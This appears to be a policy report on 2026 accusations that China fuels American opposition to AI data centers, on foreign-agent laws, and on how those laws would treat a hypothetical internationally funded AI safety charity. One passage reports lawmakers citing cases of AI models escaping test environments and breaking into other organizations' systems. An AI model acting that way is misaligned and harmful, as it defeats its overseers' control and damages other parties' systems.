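Capeloto had thought the letter might lead the department to pay closer attention in 2025 to foreign-funded or foreign-controlled groups working on AI policy. The public record does not show that it did. Mayer Brown found that most public FARA enforcement that year continued cases from before the change of administration.

GovAI also stayed involved in American policy. In its report on 2024, it said it planned to produce more research for US policymakers and to pilot a Washington fellowship for people seeking careers in American AI policy.

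## The 2026 claims that China is behind opposition to AI

Cruz's request concerned one research organization, but in 2026 Republicans in Congress and President Trump accused China of being behind the growing opposition to AI in the United States. They mostly meant opposition to data centers, the large buildings full of computers that companies need to train and run AI models.

The accusation combines three claims. Good evidence supports the first, that Chinese state outlets and covert accounts post against American data centers. The second, that a donor living in China funds American groups that oppose data centers, is also largely true. The evidence is mostly against the third, that these efforts explain why so many Americans object.

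### From a think tank's report to a grand jury

The theory was already circulating when Capelouto (2026) described it on May 5 in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*. The previous week, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centers, hosted a panel on AI with two Chinese scholars.

On May 18 the Bitcoin Policy Institute published the theory's main document, Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It describes three "vectors" of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, and the foundations of European billionaires. The institute mainly promotes cryptocurrency. Lyman had worked for Riot Platforms, a company in digital assets and AI infrastructure, and had been chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who, according to Domino Theory, had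 publicly attacked Sanders's panel. These interests are a better reason to doubt Lyman's conclusions than to doubt his figures, because readers can check many of his facts in tax filings and published articles.

Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that by early June industry groups were accusing China of using bots to stir up opposition. Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee then asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on the subject. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said that foreign adversaries "may be attempting" to influence decisions on data centers.

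Senator Tom Cotton went further in a June 10 letter, asking the Justice Department for a "full investigation" and complaining that nobody in Singham's network had faced charges under FARA (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). He also wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". The Bitcoin Policy Institute had taken that phrase from a 2024 charge sheet, in which the Delhi police set out their accusations in a case about an Indian news site. Lyman's conclusion nevertheless described the Chinese payments as "judicially identified", and Cotton's letter presented them as an established finding about the whole network.

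On June 29, Crozier (2026) reported in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* that a grand jury was looking into Singham's funding of American activism, citing one unnamed source. Grand juries decide whether to bring charges, so if the source was right, prosecutors were taking the matter seriously. But grand juries hear evidence in secret, so outsiders can't tell what prosecutors had found. No charge against Singham appears to have become public by early December.

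In a July 21 letter published by Representative Gooden's office (2026), six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to examine whether groups were properly disclosing money connected to hostile governments, and whether nonprofits were hiding foreign influence on technology policy. They also asked whether "any organizations" that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. Read literally, that question covers even groups that want stricter controls on selling chips to China.

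Nine days after the letter, Yellowhammer News' *Alabamians target of foreign influence campaign stoking opposition to data centers* (2026) connected the accusation to a city council debate in Prichard, Alabama. The headline presented as fact what the representatives had asked the department to investigate.

### Chinese state media and covert accounts

Chinese state outlets have criticized American data centers. Lyman cites an October 2025 video in which the broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for rising power prices, and a March 2026 China Daily article about soaring electricity bills. At the same time, the Chinese government was paying up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers. That contrast is good reason to question the outlets' motives. But the outlets published under their own names, and Lyman gives no figures for how many Americans saw the material or changed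 their minds because of it.

The best evidence of covert activity is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), released on the day of Cotton's letter. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. It named one "Data Center Bandwagon" and traced it to what was likely a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators wrote their instructions in Chinese and asked for English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. They also requested comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. Apparently fake accounts then posted the results on X beside links to genuine news stories.

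The other group mostly attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

Neither campaign attracted much genuine engagement. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" in the data center campaign and put the other in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such operations spread. OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centers and was itself a target, so it had a reason to exaggerate the threat. That makes its finding that the posts had almost no audience more credible.

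Other researchers have also found little evidence of Chinese involvement. Darren Linvill, who helps run a center at Clemson University that tracks online influence campaigns, told Michigan Public, "We haven't found much" (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). A researcher named Sadek, quoted in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, concluded that Americans were leading the online conversation. Sadek also found Facebook pages posting AI-generated images against data centers, but their administrators were often in Bangladesh and may only have wanted advertising money.

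A later New York Times investigation gave more weight to foreign activity. According to Alethea, a company that contributed research to it, networks linked to China and Russia were amplifying and exploiting genuine opposition that already existed. Data centers suit this tactic because they are a local issue in every state and constantly in the news. Alethea's account fits OpenAI's description of operators joining an existing argument, and does not support the idea that they started it.

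### Singham's network and the Party for Socialism and Liberation

Singham gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News review that Lyman cites. One of them, the People's Forum, has openly called him a comrade who donated most of his wealth. Some groups in his network oppose American AI projects. In January 2026 Code Pink campaigned against two Meta data centers, in Louisiana and Wyoming, and the Tricontinental Institute has argued against American restrictions on chip exports since 2021. Both groups also have other causes, so the $278 million does not measure spending on AI.

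Whether the Chinese government directs any of this work is much less certain. Lyman shows that the network's positions match Beijing's, that Tricontinental quoted a Chinese official approvingly, and that two of the network's outlets published related articles on the same day. The outlets may well have coordinated with each other, but the shared date does not show that anyone in Beijing requested the articles. An outlet that published something at Singham's request might still have to register, since he is probably a foreign principal himself. Lyman thought the public evidence already met the legal threshold, but left investigators to decide whether the three "vectors" formally coordinate.

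The second part of the Bitcoin Policy Institute's research, published on June 29, was about the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party that shares some leaders with Singham's groups. The institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op* counts 21 PSL campaigns against data centers in 14 states. It lists ten moratoriums, one ban and four abandoned projects as outcomes, and estimates the stalled investment at about $23.6 billion.

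These figures suggest that the party is active, but they don't separate its influence from that of everyone else at the meetings. The institute had already counted at least 54 local moratoriums by May. Even if PSL were solely responsible for its ten, most of the country's moratoriums would need another explanation.

A case near Atlanta shows how hard it is to assign credit for stopping a data center. *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center* (Catenacci, 2026) reported in November that a nearby PSL chapter had helped a small residents' coalition stop the project. The headline puts the party "behind" the residents, but the article describes it as helping them. The coalition objected to pollution, noise and higher energy bills, and people can sincerely hold those objections even when an outside group helps them.

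### Most of the foreign money came from Europe

The largest sum in the institute's report comes mainly from European donors whom Republican officials had already attacked over climate policy, including the Oak Foundation and Hansjörg Wyss. It has no connection to the Chinese government or to Singham.

| Figure in the institute's research | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $2 billion | Grants by six charities with foreign ties to US advocacy groups, for all causes |
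| More than $39 million | Foreign donations, mainly Swiss, British and Danish, to 12 groups that oppose data centers |
| $278 million | Singham's gifts to six US nonprofits, for all purposes |
| $1,255,000 | A Wyss Foundation grant to the charity arm of one group that signed a letter against data centers |

The $39 million is about 2 percent of the $2 billion, and it includes whatever the 12 groups spent on other work. Cotton cited only the $2 billion, in a letter about a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party", so a reader could easily mistake Swiss climate grants for Chinese money.

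Lyman looked for a Chinese connection and pointed out that Oak had paid for projects to reduce emissions from China's Belt and Road construction program, including work by an environmental group in Beijing. That money went from Switzerland to China, so it does not show that China influenced what Oak funded in the United States.

Lyman's evidence of coordination is also weak. In December 2025, more than 230 organizations, some with foreign funding, signed a letter demanding a national moratorium. Sanders's bill followed 107 days later with similar provisions. Lyman considered this too fast for a spontaneous movement, but advocacy groups write such letters because they want a legislator to introduce a bill. The speed suggests organized lobbying, which is legal and which no one had hidden.

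Lyman's better argument is that residents should be able to see who pays for the groups that advise them. He proposed a rule like FARA for foreign money in American policy advocacy. Receiving such money would trigger disclosure, and he could defend the rule without showing that foreign donors had deceived anyone. The same principle would favor disclosure by groups that campaign for data centers. Capelouto notes WIRED's report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

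### Why people object to data centers

Opposition to data centers grew very quickly. A Heatmap poll in August 2025 found voters evenly split on having one nearby, and by May 2026, 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favor, according to *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley 2026), a review of the evidence for foreign involvement. A Washington Post poll that Lyman himself cites found that support for new data centers in Virginia, the state with the most, fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026.

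The opposition also crosses party lines. In a Gallup poll cited by Fortune (2026), 75 percent of Democrats and about 63 percent of Republicans opposed data center construction. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) attributes 55 percent of the opposition to Republican leadership. A network of Marxist nonprofits is an unlikely source of Republican voters' opposition.

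Residents give local reasons for opposing data centers. Ben Green of the University of Michigan School of Information says the centers use host communities' natural resources and bring them almost no benefit, while technology companies take the profits. Green also hears wider worries about lost jobs and the environment, and says anyone who attends a town meeting can see that the anger is real. Critics of foreign influence also accept some of these concerns. Cotton wrote that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs, and Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said there were "legitimate questions", as Madhyamam reported.

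Fortune found that two others who made the accusation gave no concrete evidence. The investor Kevin O'Leary blamed China while planning a 40,000-acre data center project in Utah. Protests there led him to announce that he would halve its footprint. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". One analyst told Fortune that blaming China might help Trump politically, since data centers were dividing his supporters.

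Masley doubts that foreign campaigns have made any meaningful difference, and suggests that a huge, energy-intensive industry associated with billionaires would have provoked many Americans anyway. This view carries some weight because Masley is pro-market, calls the PSL-linked groups fringe and has little sympathy for the backlash. The polls can't rule out a small foreign effect, but a campaign large enough to turn a majority of the country against data centers in nine months should have left more evidence than posts with little or no engagement.

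Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (August 2026) took the foreign campaigns seriously but described domestic opposition as "very real". It cited a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area.

### The panel on AI's "existential threat"

Cotton's letter and the institute's report both treat a public discussion of AI risk as part of the foreign campaign. On April 29, 2026, Sanders hosted a 75-minute panel at the Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". Two of the four speakers were Chinese. Zeng Yi is the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue Lan teaches at Tsinghua University, advises China's cabinet and chairs its national expert committee on AI governance. Xue argued for "safe zones" where China and the United States could cooperate on AI safety.

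Lyman described the event as the "culmination of an influence campaign". He noted that both men had written for or appeared in Chinese state media, and that Xue had criticized American chip restrictions there. Cotton called them "Chinese government affiliates" and observed that Tsinghua hosts defense laboratories.

The audience had good reason to want to know about Xue's government role. But Sanders, an American senator, had invited the speakers, and neither Cotton nor Lyman offered evidence that anyone in Beijing had asked him to hold the event. Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, explained in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) that China's leading AI experts are the same people who advise its government. American and Chinese experts have held similar discussions on climate change. Xue is also a nonresident fellow at Brookings.

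If a government post makes a scholar's visit suspect, almost any scientific exchange with China on AI risk will look like foreign influence, because nearly all senior Chinese experts hold one. The two countries would also need these experts if they ever had to negotiate over AI safety, which Lyman accepted might happen.

Neither Cotton nor the six representatives named any American AI safety organization. In its May report, the institute named Zeng's institute in Beijing and criticized the AI Now Institute, an American research group, for publishing a guide to stopping data centers through local and state policy. The guide was about data center expansion, not catastrophic risks from AI. In the report, the institute called that part of the movement domestic and claimed only that foreign money had reached some groups likely to use such guides.

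### The Justice Department's September notice

President Trump did not distinguish local opponents of data centers from people who fear AI itself. On September 14 he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said only China was happy about it. In another post he attacked both "people that say AI is going to destroy the World" and those who say data centers are bad for their neighborhoods, describing them as revolutionaries for an "Evil Cause". On September 19 he said the government would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD" actors. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) collects these posts.

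The Justice Department issued its notice about unregistered foreign agents on September 16, between the first and last of these claims. The department said that FARA and section 951 help stop foreign governments from using hidden agents, secret money and other deception to sway public debate unlawfully, "suborn sedition" or disrupt official proceedings.

Klippenstein read the notice as a threat to critics of AI. He quoted its warning of "criminal liability" for those who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", and its mention of "public demonstrations". In his account, anyone who advanced a foreign power's goals in public would have to notify the government or risk arrest. The timing and Cotton's request three months earlier support his suspicion. He had also reported in 2025 that officials were examining Singham under NSPM-7, the president's memorandum on political violence.

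But his summary omits the requirement that a person act as an agent. In the passage quoted in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, the department says the duties apply when someone "acts in the United States as an agent" of a foreign principal or government. Wiley's lawyers therefore read the notice as a reminder of existing law. A resident who opposes a data center because of its noise does not become an agent because China would also like the project to fail.

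The notice was still "unusual", according to Aaron and Hickey's podcast *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026). Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) describes the "de-emphasis" of FARA enforcement as the main theme of the year before the notice. Wiley thought the notice might signal more cases soon.

The People's Forum also took the notice as a threat, but to a different cause. In a letter republished as Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), it said the department was targeting opponents of the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. House Republicans had subpoenaed the People's Forum and two other Singham-funded groups a few weeks earlier. Two critics each saw their own cause in the same text, which is evidence against reading it as a notice about AI in particular.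 Such a warning can also discourage lawful protest, because people who know they have no foreign principal may still wonder whether investigators will agree.

Wiley's reading is legally stronger because a press release cannot widen FARA or remove the need to prove agency. Klippenstein's reading is more useful for judging how the notice might affect behavior, since few people who see a warning about demonstrations and prison will look up how the statute defines an agent.

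### Developments since the notice

The next formal request went to the IRS. On September 23 Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, reported that Moolenaar and Representative Jason Smith, chair of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, had urged the agency to investigate China-linked money in the data center debate. The two chairmen alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt groups and social media against American AI. They had already asked the IRS in April to examine Singham's network. A group that lost its tax exemption could lose donors even if prosecutors never proved it was a foreign agent.

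The accusation did not stop voters from approving 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers in the November elections, according to *Soros Groups Orchestrated China-Funded Scheme To Harass Seattle Data Center Developers* (Catenacci, 2026). The same article reports a class action filed that week against one of George Soros's foundations. The lead plaintiff, a union electrician in Washington State, alleges that the foundation conspired in a Chinese-backed scheme to obstruct data centers in Seattle, costing him hundreds of thousands of dollars in wages. The allegations are untested, but a private lawsuit can force a foundation to pay lawyers and perhaps hand over records without any decision by the Justice Department.

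On November 19 Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had signed the July letter, and two Democrats launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that they cited recent cases in which AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. The caucus plans to seek advice from outside experts. Moran evidently sees no conflict between investigating foreign money in the AI debate and taking the dangers of AI seriously, so AI safety organizations have reason to explain their funding to him before others describe it for them.

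## How these laws would apply to an internationally funded AI safety organization

Suppose an American 501(c)(3) studies how advanced AI systems could escape human control, publishes its findings and sometimes briefs officials in Washington. Its annual budget of $4 million comes from four sources. Real organizations in the field rely on similar funders.

| Source | Share | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
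| An American foundation | 45% | $1.8 million |
| A wealthy individual in Estonia | 30% | $1.2 million |
| A British government research grant | 15% | $600,000 |
| Small donors in the United States | 10% | $400,000 |

The two foreign sources together provide $1.8 million, the same amount as the American foundation.

### Who pays for AI safety work

Most money for AI safety comes from one American funder, Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

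The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, puts Coefficient's 2025 grants slightly higher, at $400 million. The next largest funders gave $60 million, $35 million and $30 million. On these figures, Coefficient provided more than 70 percent of the total and the top four about 95 percent. The estimates are rough, exclude governments and may count some grants twice, but small errors would not change the finding that funding is highly concentrated.

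The best-known foreign donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside evaluators to recommend grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million for the 2025 round, nearly all of it general support. Recipients included the American policy groups AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000) and Encode ($516,000). Some of the money depended on the recipients finding other donors, partly to make them more independent.

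Other funders are harder to assign to a country. Macroscopic, which gave the $30 million, is a Swiss nonprofit. Longview Philanthropy, founded in London, directed over $50 million in 2025 and lists US policy advocacy among the areas it supported. But it mainly advises other donors, so the nationality of the money depends on the donor.

The British government also funds research abroad. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million program whose first recipients include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. The grants went to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Canadian and Australian government bodies are partners, so a grant from this British program may have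 several sponsors.

### The charity under each foreign law

The charity would fare very differently if the United States had the laws that Russia, Hungary, Georgia and Israel adopted.

| Law | Result for the charity |
|---|---|
| Hungary, 2017 | Must register, because its foreign income is more than 60 times the threshold, and must name both foreign funders |
| Georgia, 2024 | Must register, because 45 percent is above the 20 percent threshold |
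| Georgia, grant rules since 2026 | Needs government consent for both foreign grants if they might be used to influence policy |
| Russia, 2022 | Can be listed even if it returns all its foreign money |
| Israel, 2016 | Not covered, because a foreign government provides only 15 percent of its budget |

The Russian law could cover the charity because its staff attended a workshop in Oxford, were persuaded by a British colleague's argument and published an article about it.

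If the charity opened an office in Tbilisi, the American foundation's grant would count as foreign too. Whether a group's funding brings it under one of these laws therefore depends as much on where the group works as on who funds it.

Some American state laws also apply based on the money an organization receives. Kansas, for example, limits the foreign income of donors to campaigns on state constitutional amendments. The charity would exceed that limit, so it could not give such a campaign even $1,000 of the money it raised from small donors.

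### What each funder asked for

FARA has no percentage threshold, so the charity's lawyers would have to examine each relationship separately. The American foundation is not a foreign principal, but some American funders pass on other people's money. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. If a foreign donor requested particular advocacy through an American funder, the charity could still become that donor's agent.

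The Estonian donor is a foreign principal because he lives abroad. Whether the charity is his agent depends on the terms of his $1.2 million donation and on what he says afterward.

The case for registration is weak if Tallinn gives the money as general support and the charity decides by itself to brief Congress on a bill requiring emergency shutdown systems for AI. He may well favor such a bill. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, his published priorities include off-switches, liability laws and speed limits on AI development. But a published list of priorities is a general appeal, and agreeing with it does not make someone his agent.

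Suppose the foreign donor sets aside $300,000 of the gift for a campaign to pass the bill, and the agreement requires the charity to brief 40 congressional offices and report on each meeting. The charity is very probably his agent, because he has requested specific political work from a particular group. A consultant the charity hired for the campaign might also be an agent, since a foreign principal is paying for the whole project. The campaign would also use up most of the $350,000 that a charity of this size may spend on lobbying.

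Even if a donor gives general support, the charity could fall under the law by acting on a single specific request that the donor later emails.

The charity could still claim the exemption for "other activities". Its best argument would be that the bill concerns American companies and protects the American public. But Morrison Foerster describes a May 2025 opinion in which the Justice Department refused the exemption to an employee of an intergovernmental organization, partly because the organization was not a "foreign corporation". An individual donor is not a corporation either, so the same reasoning could count against the charity. The department has not applied this reading consistently, so the charity could not be sure the exemption would cover it.

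General support also carries some risk. In an October 2024 opinion, the department told an American media company to register partly because it was using a loan from its foreign parent to pay its start-up costs. The company had also committed to promoting a foreign country's goals, which the charity has not done.

The British grant is half as large as the Estonian gift but may carry more legal risk because its terms involve the funder closely in the work. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a shortlisted applicant spends four weeks refining its proposal with a "research sponsor" from the program. The institute then pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones, and checks at the end whether the project delivered the promised work. The institute's *Grants* describes a smaller program that requires regular progress meetings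 and funds research that could support advice on AI policy.

These are sensible ways to manage public money, but they also resemble the detailed tasks and progress reports that the Justice Department has treated as evidence of agency. If the charity uses the grant only to test whether AI models deceive their users, it is doing research and probably does not have to register. But if its staff take the results to the Commerce Department and recommend a testing rule, the charity could be Britain's agent under the stricter of the Justice Department's views about work with foreign governments, and could lose the exemption for "other activities".

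A court might well reject that theory if nobody in London had mentioned American policy. The charity should still review the British grant first, though most critics would start with the larger gift from Estonia.

### Pressure without a conviction

Someone who wants to harm the charity can do so without a conviction, because the charity has to pay lawyers to answer an inquiry from the FARA unit or Congress even if it can show that it has no duty to register. If the lawyers spend 150 hours on the reply at $600 an hour, the bill is $90,000, nearly a quarter of what the small donors give in a year.

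A state attorney general could subpoena the names of those small donors. Since the *First Choice* ruling, the charity can immediately challenge the demand in federal court. A challenge would not help the Estonian if his gift was already public, but the option might reassure someone who gives $50 a month and doesn't want state officials to know.

An American charity may accept foreign donations, so the IRS could not withdraw its tax exemption merely because 45 percent of its income came from abroad. In a tax review, the IRS could examine whether the charity had exceeded its lobbying limit or taken part in an election. A donor who heard about the review might wait for the result before giving again.

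Loss of funding would be the most serious consequence. Suppose the charity has $1 million in reserve. If both foreign funders leave, its income falls $150,000 a month short of its spending, and the reserve lasts less than seven months. Losing the American foundation would have the same effect. Because Britain pays in arrears, the charity would also have spent about $50,000 on each month of research before it learned that a payment was not coming. If a bank closed the charity's account, the charity could be unable to pay staff even if every funder stayed.

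### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also try to obtain a critic's donor information through a lawsuit. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor and was trying to stop its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized the plan. NBC News counted at least seven recipients.

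Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and was pushing for SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home at dinnertime and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group, The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked about the group's funding and the journalists, congressional offices and others it had talked to about the restructuring.

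OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had entered the case on Musk's side and that several other groups had opposed the restructuring at about the same time. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was involved. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

OpenAI's question about Musk was reasonable, because a court would have good reason to want to know if someone suing a company were secretly paying apparently independent groups to support the case. But OpenAI could have asked only for records of payments from Musk and messages with his representatives. Encode's private discussions of a California bill had much less to do with his lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, publicly criticized the company's approach.

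In a federal lawsuit, a lawyer can issue this kind of subpoena without asking a judge. If the recipient objects, the other side must ask the court to enforce it. The First Amendment gives some protection here too, because enforcement requires a court order. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit let the sponsors of Proposition 8 withhold private strategy messages from their opponents in a lawsuit. But an organization with two employees has to find a lawyer before it can use that protection. Johnston also said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after the subpoena.

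The hypothetical charity would be most exposed to this tactic if it joined a lawsuit. Filing a brief in support of one side would give the other side an obvious reason to ask who paid for it, though the charity would not forfeit its rights by filing.

### Offices in London and Brussels

If the charity opened a London office, it would have to consider the UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 1, 2025. The scheme's first tier requires people to register within 28 days if a foreign power directs them to influence British politics. The second tier covers a much wider range of activities, but only for countries that the government lists, which were Russia and Iran when the scheme began.

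A "foreign power" means a government, one of its agencies or a ruling party, so private donors fall outside the first tier. The charity could take money from the Estonian and American foundations and lobby British ministers for stricter AI laws without registering. The British grant would not count because the British government is not a foreign power under the scheme. Funding alone does not count as direction, but the charity would have to register if an American agency instructed it to press ministers for a particular rule. Failing to register under the first tier can lead to two years in prison.

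The scheme is much less burdensome for this charity than FARA. But staff who exchange drafts with officials from several countries would need to record whether anyone gave them instructions.

In December 2023, the European Commission proposed a directive on interest representation on behalf of third countries, meaning governments outside the EU. It would apply to groups that provide lobbying or similar services for such a government, and to bodies whose actions are attributable to such a government. General funding unconnected to a particular lobbying service would not count. The proposal was still pending in August 2026. European nonprofits had feared that other governments would cite the directive to justify their own laws, as India's ambassador did that month.

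In Brussels, Britain would be the charity's foreign funder, because it has been a third country since it left the EU. The Estonian donor would not be foreign, because he is a citizen of an EU country. The research grant would still not require registration, because research is not a lobbying service. The proposed directive would apply if Britain paid the charity to argue for a change to the EU's AI rules, but not if the Estonian donor requested and funded the same campaign.

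### Precautions and their costs

The charity could begin with the inventory that FARA.us recommends. It would list its foreign income and partnerships, its meetings with American officials and journalists, and any foreign-funded projects in the United States. It would also record whether staff ever advise foreigners on what to say to American officials. For an organization whose researchers talk to colleagues in Oxford every week, an honest inventory could take days, and it would create a document that someone might later subpoena.

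Clear grant terms are the cheapest protection. The agreement with the Estonian donor could provide general support and leave all policy decisions to the charity's board. FARA.us warns that a clause saying the charity is not the donor's agent offers no protection if the donor gives instructions anyway. Staff therefore have to refuse some of the donor's requests, and a donor who expects to shape a campaign may fund another group instead.

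The British grant needs a narrower agreement, limited to research that the charity will publish. The charity could assign the project to people who do not brief American officials. In a small organization, however, the person who understands the results best would then be unable to explain them to Congress.

An advisory opinion could settle some of the uncertainty. The fee is small, but the request has to describe an actual arrangement and identify the parties, so the charity would be giving the enforcement agency facts it could use in a case against the charity. If the agency concludes that the charity must register, the charity will find it very hard to carry on as before. An opinion is most useful before the charity signs an unusual grant, when it can still decline it.

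Declining foreign money would help with a money trigger, but the charity would have to decline a lot. Its domestic income is $2.2 million. To stay within a 20 percent threshold, it could accept no more than $550,000 from abroad:

$550,000 ÷ ($2,200,000 + $550,000) = 20%

To bring foreign funding down to 20 percent of its budget, the organization would have to give up $1.25 million of it, shrinking the budget from $4 million to $2.75 million. Refusing all the Estonian donor's money would not be enough, since the British grant would then make up 21 percent of the smaller budget. If the organization kept all the money from both foreign funders, it would need another $5 million from American donors.

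Under FARA, returning the $1.2 million might achieve nothing, because a charity that kept lobbying at the Estonian's request could still be his agent. Controlling what funders may ask for protects an American organization much better than aiming for a particular share of foreign funding. A reserve of six or nine months' spending would protect it better still, although funders often prefer their money to be spent.

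### Industry campaigns and the case for disclosing more

The same rules can apply to campaigns against AI regulation. If a foreign chipmaker asks an American trade association to fight a licensing bill, the association may be its agent under FARA. Work for a foreign company will often be easier to exempt, though, because the exemption for "other activities" fits foreign corporations better than nonprofits. If an American trade association and an American charity lobbied on opposite sides of the same bill, each at a foreign party's request, only the charity might have to register.

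American money raises a different problem, which is that super PACs can disclose their donors late. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Those names are public, but Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a related group, Building the Future, reported no donations up to September 30. It had just spent $400,000 supporting a candidate in South Carolina, so it had presumably raised the money after that date, and voters could see its advertising before they could find out who had paid for it.

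Critics make a similar complaint about AI safety groups. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner in September, reported that allies of the AI company Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about the technology's dangers. The concern has a factual basis. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021. Moskovitz, Macroscopic (under an earlier name) and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, also invested. Several of the field's largest funders therefore had a financial interest in a company that their grantees may study, criticize or compare with its rivals.

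Funding an organization does not prove control over it. The Washington Examiner's earlier article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to cover AI in established newsrooms. The center said its donors have no editorial control and its fellows have complete autonomy. NBC had told its audience that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, partly funded the center. That kind of disclosure lets the audience take the funding into account when judging the article.

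Some attacks on the field's donors are much less careful. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* accuses a network around Moskovitz of using safety groups to "launder donor intent", and cites $3.9 billion in grants by Coefficient. But Coefficient also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and AI safety accounted for only about a third of its giving in 2025. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's coverage of the report deceptive.

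Such exaggeration would be easier to correct if the groups disclosed more about their funding. Many large grants are already public, but usually on the funder's website. Someone reading a charity's report on Anthropic may not know to check the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, and the list doesn't show that the donor invested in the company.

On one page, the invented charity could name its three large funders, give each one's share of the budget, explain what the grants are for and say whether any funder holds shares in an AI company. It could leave out the small donors, because the public would learn almost nothing from their names and publishing them might expose the donors to harassment. The Estonian would lose some privacy and might object, but an official or journalist could judge the charity's independence without relying on an opponent's account.

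AI companies should meet the same standard. Anthropic announced its donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and explained which rules it wanted. Nonprofits that campaign for lighter regulation could name the companies and investors that fund them. OpenAI's lawyers could have learned a good deal about its critics' funding from disclosures like these, though they would still have had no good reason to demand Encode's private messages about a bill.
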